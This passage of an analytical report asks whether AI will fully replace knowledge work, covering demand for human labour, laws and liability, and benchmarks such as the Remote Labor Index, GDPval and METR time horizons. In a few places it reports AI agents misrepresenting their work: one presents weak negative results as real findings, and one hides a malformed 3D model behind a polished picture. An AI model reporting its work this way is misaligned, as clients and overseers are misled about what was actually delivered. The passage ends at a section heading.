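High costs can delay automation for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of computer vision, which found that people would remain worth employing at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. But a cost that halves every year falls by a factor of about a million in 20 years, so it is unlikely to prevent automation permanently.

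### Customers who want a person

Some customers want a human to do the work, even if a machine could do it better. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. People watch sport partly for the human struggle, so it is hard to say how much computing would be equivalent to an athlete's work. Most sport isn't knowledge work, but customers might also want a human therapist, tutor or novelist.

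Restrepo answers that enough computing could make up for the missing human. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist, or would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked a human touch. So he gives this kind of work a high but finite α.

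His answer is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but much less so where customers are partly paying for the human. A reader who wants a person's own account of their childhood cannot get it from a machine at any price, because the machine did not have that childhood. If α is infinite for such work, the limit on wages disappears. If incomes rose a hundredfold and people spent 1% of them on things that only a human can provide, that spending would equal all of today's income.

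Thompson and colleagues note good evidence that people spend more of their money on health care, education and entertainment as they become richer. They also mention "positional goods", which people value because others don't have them. A human tutor might become one if every child had an excellent AI tutor. But the evidence on spending comes from a time when people provided most of those services, so it does not show whether customers wanted human providers or only the services.

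*A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines which jobs would survive if AI could outperform people at all mental and physical labour, for reasons other than human labour being cheap. Even modest demand for such jobs could prevent the deployment endpoint, but demand would have to be very large to keep most of today's knowledge workers employed.

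Economic growth would not require customers to give up their preference, either. Thompson and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about how different kinds of work combine into output, tasks that are never automated are not bottlenecks, and the economy can grow without limit.

### How long people and AI will work together

Seb Krier, who writes about AI policy, expects a long period in which people and AI do most work together. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this period the "Cyborg Era" in his reply, *And once they take our jobs*, which quotes Krier at length. Krier points out that AI becomes good at different things at different times, that firms need products suited to their circumstances as well as capable models, and that they have to reorganise to get any value from AI. He compares the process with immigration and international trade, which have brought new workers into economies unevenly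 over many years.

Krier thinks people and AI would stop working together only if four demanding conditions were met: AI was so much better that a person got in the way, computing was abundant, the other bottlenecks were gone, and nobody valued things for being made by a human. Until then, he argues, a person who adds even a little to what AI can do alone still has a comparative advantage. He also thinks people will keep finding new things to want, since the world today has more problems to solve than the ancient world did, even though machines now do almost everything people did then.

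Mowshowitz thinks this is one of the better optimistic accounts, but he calls the period "a transitional state". Krier told him that by a long time he meant around 10 to 20 years, which Mowshowitz considers plausible if AI does not start to improve itself rapidly. He expects unemployment to rise steadily during the second half of the period, because people would have to change jobs repeatedly as AI moved into the new ones.

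His main objection is that new wants create jobs for people only if people are better than AI at meeting them, or at least useful enough to be worth hiring. Once AI can learn a new job faster than a person can, it does that job from the start. Krier's point about ever-changing wants therefore implies that there will always be more work, but not that people will do it.

Mowshowitz also thinks joint work could end before all of Krier's conditions are met. Including people slows the work as well as adding wages, and a firm may need only a few of them. Krier suggests that human taste could remain valuable because it changes faster than AI can copy it. Mowshowitz replies that very few people have ever earned a living from their taste. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on LessWrong, raises a similar doubt about how many workers have the judgement and inside knowledge to be useful partners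 for AI.

Average pay can be misleading as automation nears completion. In Edhan and Hellman's model, an employer keeps a person in a job as long as at least one of the job's essential tasks needs a human. The number of these jobs falls, but their average pay can hold steady or rise. For example, if 1,000 jobs paying $50,000 each shrank to 100 jobs paying $60,000 each, average pay would rise by 20%, while total pay would fall from $50 million to $6 million.

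Krier and Mowshowitz are closer than they first appear on how long people will work jointly with AI. Krier accepts that AI may one day do everything without human help, and Mowshowitz, who expects full replacement in the long run, excludes jobs that consist of literally being a human. Mowshowitz has the better argument about most knowledge workers, since Krier gives no reason why joint work should last once people have stopped adding anything. But if some of those human-only jobs are knowledge work, Mowshowitz's forecast also stops short of the deployment endpoint.

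Mowshowitz also warns that all these models assume people will stay in control of the economy and that it will still serve them. He does not expect this by default once AI is capable enough.

### The assumption that decides

Suppose that people do remain in control. AI then replaces them completely only if, for every kind of knowledge work ω,

A × α(ω) < w(ω) + c(ω)

The left side is the cost of the computing that would replace one person, including any extra cost of satisfying a customer who would prefer a human. On the right, w(ω) is the lowest pay for which somebody would do the work, and c(ω) is the other costs of employing them. If even one kind of knowledge work permanently fails this test, replacement is partial.

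Whether replacement is full or partial depends on whether a person will always be cheaper than AI for some knowledge work. The models can't be used to determine this, because the size of α, or how it changes, is an assumption in each of them. Scarce computing and expensive accuracy both raise the cost of automation, but technical progress can lower it again. If buyers want a human and no machine can satisfy them, that cost is infinite, so this preference is the most plausible source of permanent human work.

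The right side could rise or fall. If governments shared out the income from computing, as Restrepo suggests they might, people could afford to turn down badly paid work, and w would rise. Firms might then automate the remaining jobs partly because nobody wanted them. But Thompson and colleagues point out that people whose basic needs are met may look for work that lets them create or learn. A novelist with a comfortable income might write for almost nothing, so even a very cheap machine could not undercut her by much.

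## Laws, liability and slow adoption

People may keep doing a task even when AI can do it better and more cheaply. The law may reserve the task for people, nobody may want to accept liability for the AI's mistakes, or the firm may have to reorganise before the AI is useful. Unlike a ban on developing AI, these obstacles affect only the deployment endpoint. Each can delay it but would have to be permanent to prevent it. Most obstacles weaken as people gain experience with a technology or lose business to rivals who use it.

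### Why adoption lags behind the laboratory

The best-known account of slow adoption is Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor. They divide AI's progress into four stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require changes to organisations, habits and laws. A laboratory can speed up invention, but the later stages depend mostly on people outside it.

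The electric factory is a historical example of slow adoption. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

The accountant's practice would face this problem on a small scale. Software that writes a monthly report in a minute saves little time if clients post their receipts at the end of the month and the owner reads every report on a Friday. The practice would have to change how it collects documents and decide which reports still need checking. This kind of obstacle only delays automation, because a new practice can build its work around the software from the start and take the old one's clients.

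In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan lists other barriers that no new model will remove by itself. AI systems are unreliable and hard to connect to existing systems, and they lack professional knowledge that nobody has written down. Regulation also often prohibits their use. He thinks there are often good reasons for the regulation, but that it "will need to be modified". He says "we will definitely get there", and expects people to deal with these barriers over a couple of decades.

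So Narayanan treats these barriers only as delays. He is confident that human work will last because of the shift towards directing and controlling AI. He also wants laws to stop AI from owning and running companies, because he thinks that would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity even if the AI behaved well.

Narayanan also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguishes four things that people often confuse: AI that builds its own successor (recursive self-improvement), humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says none of them implies any of the others. For example, even if a laboratory built an AI that excelled at designing drugs, clinical trials would still need thousands of people and could take 10 to 15 years.

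He says the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He does not expect this soon, because he thinks self-improvement would first help with things that are easy to check, such as speed, and much less with creativity.

The exception applies to some of his barriers more than others. An AI that could do the work of managers and software engineers could also plan a firm's reorganisation and connect its systems, which might cut the delay from decades to a few years. But it could not make a ten-year trial finish in one year, and it would have no power to repeal a law.

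### Licences and liability in medicine

American state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. Software cannot sit the exams or hold the licence, so even accurate software cannot legally prescribe unless the law changes. The law has begun to change in Utah, where state officials can waive laws for AI companies with promising technology. In December 2025 they began a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions. For the pilot, Utah waived rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and prescribing at a distance (Zinsmaster, 2026, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

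The chatbot confirms that the patient is in Utah, checks the existing prescription, and asks about side effects and other medicines. It sends doubtful cases to a doctor and the rest to a pharmacy, for $4 each. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD medication and injections, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then, Zinsmaster writes, a random sample of about 10%.

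If a doctor needs three minutes to check a renewal, checking 100,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Checking a tenth of them takes 500 hours. The software is the same in both cases, so most of the saving in human work comes from relaxing the rule.

The American Medical Association objected, warning of serious risks to patients. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and that 11 of them asked Utah in March to halt it, but the state did not. The five people overseeing the pilot are AI specialists, none of them doctors. In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to end those reviews soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the experiment included pilots by four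 companies, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

Liability is a separate obstacle. A patient harmed by a doctor can sue, and the state can take away the doctor's licence. Software has no money or licence to lose, so a hospital may employ a doctor partly so that someone is accountable for errors. Doctronic has dealt with the financial side by buying malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician.

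To set a sensible price, insurers must know how often a system causes harm, and measuring that takes many cases. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company did the review itself, on a different kind of work, and 500 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. Even if a system harmed nobody in 500 cases, its true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 170. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 cases in a row without harm. A large pilot can collect that many, so liability probably delays automation in most fields without preventing it. But insurance cannot satisfy people who want someone to be punished or to resign, and that demand may last longest in public life.

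Unlike Utah, California has restricted AI's role in professional work. One of the bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another bars lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

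### Rules that a person must oversee or decide

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" when it is used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and override or stop them. But the Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. One person could oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, so the human role that the Act requires preserves few jobs.

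The rule is also not yet in force. It was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties, including human oversight, have not changed, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension.

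The postponement may leave some systems outside the rules for much longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its developers significantly change its design. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Joana Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before the rules apply "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption at the end of 2030. The exemption may matter less than critics fear, because AI products soon become outdated unless companies significantly change them.

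So far the EU has delayed its rule about human oversight but not abandoned it, so the delay does not prove that economic competition defeats rules of this kind. The amendment's stated aim was to make Europe more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, but its text attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

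California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is more specific. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the system's output, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to define it.

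Newsom had vetoed a wider version a year earlier because he considered its restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That version also covered hiring, promotion and contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Unions backed the law that passed, but it still lets employers replace staff with AI, provided that a person makes the decision to dismiss them. A companion law only requires employers to disclose such replacement in the notices they must already give before mass layoffs. The requirement for a human decision also applies only while a firm has employees to dismiss, so a company with no staff would not need a person to comply with it.

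### A ban that has lasted since 1949

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and every station there must still employ attendants to do a job that customers in other states do themselves. Lawmakers gave safety as the main reason. Shore News Network's *How This 80 Year Old Law Will Probably Keep Buc-ees Out* quotes the pollster Patrick Murray, who says that small station owners also wanted protection from large stations that needed self-service to be profitable. The ban still keeps one large competitor, the Texas chain Buc-ee's, out of the state, according to Deminski (2026) in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*.

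A rule can outlive its purpose because the people who gain from it care more than the people who pay for it. Suppose a ban saves 10,000 jobs paying $50,000 a year and costs 40 million customers $20 each. Customers lose $800 million in total, while the workers would lose at most $500 million without the ban, but hardly anyone will campaign to save $20. The same imbalance can help unions and professional bodies defend rules about AI. They may lose influence as automation shrinks their membership, although a small profession that controls its own licences can remain influential.

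Oregon had a similar ban for decades and relaxed it in 2023. Drivers in 20 rural counties can now serve themselves at any station, but in the other 16 counties, stations can offer self-service at no more than half their pumps. A bill before New Jersey's legislature would also keep some attendants by requiring stations with more than four dispensers to offer attendant service from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. These cases suggest that states may give up such rules only partly.

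New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has survived for more than 75 years, even though nearly every other state allowed self-service, so competition does not always end a costly rule. But pumping petrol is a small part of the economy. A state that required human labour throughout medicine, law and finance would pay far more for it, and voters would be more likely to notice.

### Rivals without the rule

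The usual reply to these examples is that firms and countries without such rules will outcompete those that have them, but this depends on where customers can buy. A rule that binds every clinic in California prevents any of them from undercutting the others with an AI doctor. Doctronic cannot take their patients either, because its system renews prescriptions only for people physically in Utah. Such rules give much less protection to work that can easily be done abroad. If a country required humans to do all its bookkeeping, its companies could buy cheaper bookkeeping abroad unless the law also prevented that.

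Even when customers can't leave, a rule's opponents can point to places that manage without it. If Utah's patients get $4 renewals for ten years and come to no harm, doctors elsewhere will find it harder to argue that such renewals are dangerous. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, ABC News reports, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A serious accident could instead lead more states to adopt California's approach.

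Full deployment requires every country to give up its rules requiring humans to do knowledge work, which could take a very long time. Suppose 200 countries each require a human for some kind of knowledge work, and each has a 1% chance of repealing its rule in any year. After 200 years, about 27 would still have the rule on average, and after 500 years one or two would. Countries copy each other, so the real process could be much faster, but they could also bring a rule back.

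A rule that requires human work can also remain in force while the work disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that requiring a person to approve every action of an AI removes much of the benefit of automation. In most cases, they expect the person to start approving actions without checking them or the firm to lose to a less careful rival. An accountant who signs 400 sets of accounts a year has 800 hours of work if she reviews each one for two hours, but less than three and a half hours if she spends 30 seconds on each.

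Lawmakers can try to prevent this. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that California's law on dismissals does not let a manager merely approve the system's decision. But an AI could also assemble the personnel files and draft the manager's reasons, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether the manager had thought about them. Some rules even reward a token review. According to The Decoder, the EU's requirement to label certain AI-written text apparently does not apply once a person has reviewed the text. A quick look may therefore be enough to avoid the label.

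If someone were still paid to sign off on AI's work without reviewing it, the world would not strictly have reached the deployment endpoint. But AI would be doing all the work except the signing, and one person could sign off on what hundreds of colleagues used to do.

### Courts, public offices and elected posts

Rules that require a human are most likely to last where the organisation following them has no competitors. A criminal defendant, for example, cannot choose a cheaper court, and a slow court does not go out of business. A country that kept human judges in its criminal courts would not lose much trade to one that replaced them. Many people also think that only another person has the right to send someone to prison, and making software more accurate would not resolve that objection.

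Commercial disputes are different, since companies can often agree to use private arbitrators or another country's courts. Governments also want to save money, so a state might let AI decide small claims and give the loser a right of appeal to a human judge. If 2% of losers appealed, judges would hear only one small claim in fifty, although the right to a human judge would formally remain. Tax and benefit offices could do the same. They would save money even though they have no competitors, and the public is less attached to human tax inspectors than to human judges.

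Elected posts are better protected. Members of the US House of Representatives, for example, must be at least 25 years old and have been citizens for seven years. Letting an AI hold a seat would take a constitutional amendment, which normally needs two-thirds votes in each house of Congress and approval by three-quarters of the states. Members would have to vote to let software compete for their jobs. Foreign rivals would put little pressure on them to do so, because legislators can take an AI's advice as quickly as they like and still keep their seats.

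Legislators are paid for their judgement, so their work is knowledge work. If even one country kept a paid human parliament permanently, the deployment endpoint would never be reached. But Congress has only 535 voting members, and protecting their jobs would not protect the jobs of the millions of people who do knowledge work for firms with competitors.

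## Tests of AI systems on whole pieces of work

Even where the law lets a firm use AI, the work must meet a standard its customers accept. Most AI tests use short questions with known answers. A few use assignments that took professionals hours or weeks, and the results vary widely. In 2026 the best systems solved nearly every problem in one of the hardest mathematics tests, but completed fewer than one in six ordinary freelance projects.

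### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a test of whether AI could replace a freelancer. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

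An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself, receives the brief and the files and must produce everything the client asked for. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. Its "automation rate" is the share of projects it passes.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, dates the increase to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1% (*Import AI 464*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, so the best score may now be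 higher.

Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The Center says the critic improved the results.

Some failures were hard to spot. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which evaluators could see only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge to assess projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while human evaluators passed 6.3%, so a firm that relied on such a judge would send its clients a lot of bad work.

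Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI had reached the capability endpoint. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could pass every project and still be unable to chase the accountant's clients for missing documents. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar conclusion about this index and two other tests. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores rise, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

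### Professional documents

OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models were approaching the experts' quality and that scores had risen at a roughly steady rate.

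On this kind of test, an AI that was as good as the professional would score 50% if the graders never declared a tie, because it would win half the comparisons. A score of 100% would mean that the AI won every comparison.

GDPval showed AI performing close to the level of professionals, but the Remote Labor Index, published within weeks of it, showed AI failing 97.5% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval concentrates on tasks many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The projects in their Remote Labor Index are longer and often require design or video software. An accountant's monthly report is more like a GDPval task, and an animated advertisement is typical of the Remote Labor Index. No test uses a representative sample of all knowledge work, so no single percentage measures how far AI is from full automation.

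OpenAI built GDPval and uses it to test the models it sells, but it published 220 of the tasks so that others could check its results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2, a model released in November 2026, include a test labelled "DGPval v2 (internal)". If that is a new version of GDPval, outsiders will find its results harder to check.

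### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People with relevant experience first attempt most of the tasks, and AI agents then attempt each one six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

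*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The curve METR fits has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

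P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If b is 0.5, so that success falls more gradually, it is a sixteenth. The two horizons are far apart because an agent's failures are spread over tasks of many lengths.

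Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. With b equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the figure that would matter most to an employer who wanted to stop checking the work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

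Tasks near a model's 50% horizon can also differ widely in how often the model succeeds at them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could give it those tasks immediately.

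METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until late 2026. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs many tasks that the model completes and many that it fails. If a set contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would change the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points and could move the estimated horizon by many hours.

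The human times are uncertain too. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human completion time and uses an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 16 hours could be seven or 37.

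Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this finding affects how to interpret past growth more than recent growth.

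METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its human times are for people new to a project, who need much longer than those who normally do the work. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the Remote Labor Index and found that success did not fall as human time rose. Agents failed at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. On such varied work, a longer horizon does not mean that agents are closer to doing the remaining tasks.

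### Results from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed its own researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October, the share they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

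After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculates from these data that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. For agents at Google, he calculates about nine minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice.

A large part of that gap may arise because METR measures tasks by the time they take newcomers to the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten leaves real work about three to four times as hard for AI as the chart implies. If the horizon doubles every four months, a fourfold gap amounts to a delay of eight months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October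 than the extrapolations did. That comparison covers only a few months at one company, but if the gap keeps growing, forecasts based on METR's chart will be wrong by years.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can mark. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the problems, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong systems (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

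ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the puzzle.

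Low scores on these tests can rise quickly, so they are weak evidence of a limit. Someone who concluded from the 0.5% score in March that AI could not learn new puzzles would have been wrong by September. But developers can improve a system quickly on such tests partly because they can let it make many attempts and reward the ones that a computer marks as correct. This is harder when it takes months to find out whether an answer was good.

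Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the answers even with full access to the web. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

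The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring two and one out of six. It proposed research directions close to those the authors had chosen, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. In both cases it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. It finished early and spent less than half of its credit. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

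The study covered only two papers, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's answer to a question they had already answered their own way. The study also did not compare the AI with human researchers who had only six days. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had already argued that AI would change the economy slowly. Still, the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the authors, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the test on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

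METR's newer tests had similar results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI tests for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Mowshowitz's view, GPT-6.2 Astra similarly solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

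AI's lag in judgement could prevent full automation or only delay it, depending on the cause. If developers have less feedback on judgement to train on, they can collect more, and full automation comes later. If no amount of feedback were enough, people would still have to do some knowledge work. The tests so far show that judgement lags but not why, and METR has only just begun to measure it.

### What an accepted piece of work costs

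Even an agent that can do a task may cost more than a person, because somebody has to pay for its failures. If each attempt costs *a*, checking an attempt costs *c*, and a fraction *p* of attempts are good enough, then one accepted piece of work costs on average

(a + c) / p

In the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount and a client needed $15 worth of time to check each result, an accepted project would cost about $1,040, because only 15.8% of attempts succeeded. The median human project cost $200. The real figure for Fable 5 would be lower, since many projects did not use the whole budget.

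Cheaper AI and more reliable AI both reduce this cost. If the price of an attempt fell tenfold to $15, an accepted project would cost about $190. If the price stayed at $150 but 80% of attempts succeeded, it would cost about $206. If the AI were free but still succeeded 15.8% of the time, checking alone would cost $95 per accepted project, so below a certain reliability, falling prices cannot make AI cheaper than a person.

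Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much the total cost of their 240 projects would fall if a client always used the cheapest method that worked. They leave out the money spent on failed attempts, so the result is accurate only for a client who knows in advance which projects the AI will complete.

The price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling. Mowshowitz writes that in most of OpenAI's launch charts, the GPT-6.2 models reach any given score at a dramatically lower price than Anthropic's. The price of using the best model available can still rise. The Center for AI Safety normally allows $50 per project but tripled that for Fable 5 because the model costs more to run. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, on top of the cost of employing the researcher.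 For the premise about cost, the price of a fixed standard of work matters more, since a firm replacing its accountant only needs a model good enough to do the accounts well.

### Two curves that begin the same way

Scores on most of these tests are rising, but the rise so far does not show how high they will go. New abilities often follow an S-curve, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. METR considered fitting an S-curve to its time horizons but decided against it because it had seen no slowdown. It warns that when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or final levels.

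A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose AI can do 2% of the tasks on some test today, and the share at first nearly doubles each year. Two curves that fit this description are

Full curve: S(t) = 100 / (1 + 49 × 2^(−t))

Partial curve: S(t) = 85 / (1 + 41.5 × 2^(−t))

S is the percentage of tasks that AI can do after t years. The full curve levels off at 100% and the partial curve at 85%.

| Year | Full curve | Partial curve |
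|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 73.1% |
| 12 | 98.8% | 84.1% |

After four years, AI can do about twelve times as many tasks as at the start, but the two curves are still less than one percentage point apart. On a test of 240 tasks, chance alone could move a score at that level by about five points either way. The results would fit either curve until about year seven, when the gap becomes clearly larger than the margin of error.

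A score well above 85% would rule out the partial curve. Some evidence would come earlier, because yearly gains start to shrink halfway to the final level, which is at 50% of tasks on the full curve and 42.5% on the partial curve. Telling such close points apart would take frequent and accurate measurements, and real progress may not follow such a neat curve.

Which tasks the models fail may be more informative than the total score. If each new generation of models completes some tasks that no earlier model could do, there is no sign of a fixed set of tasks that AI cannot do. If every generation fails the same 36 of the 240 tasks, while scores on the other 204 approach 100%, a limit at 85% becomes much more plausible. Researchers could start looking for this pattern long before the total score levels off if they published results for each task.

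Even then, a new method might end the plateau. Researchers would also have to check that the plateau was caused by a limit of the AI and not of the test. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, they could pay a second professional to do each project. If the second professional's work also fell short of the first's on 15% of the projects, an AI that levelled off at 85% would already be as good as a person.

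## What has happened in occupations and firms

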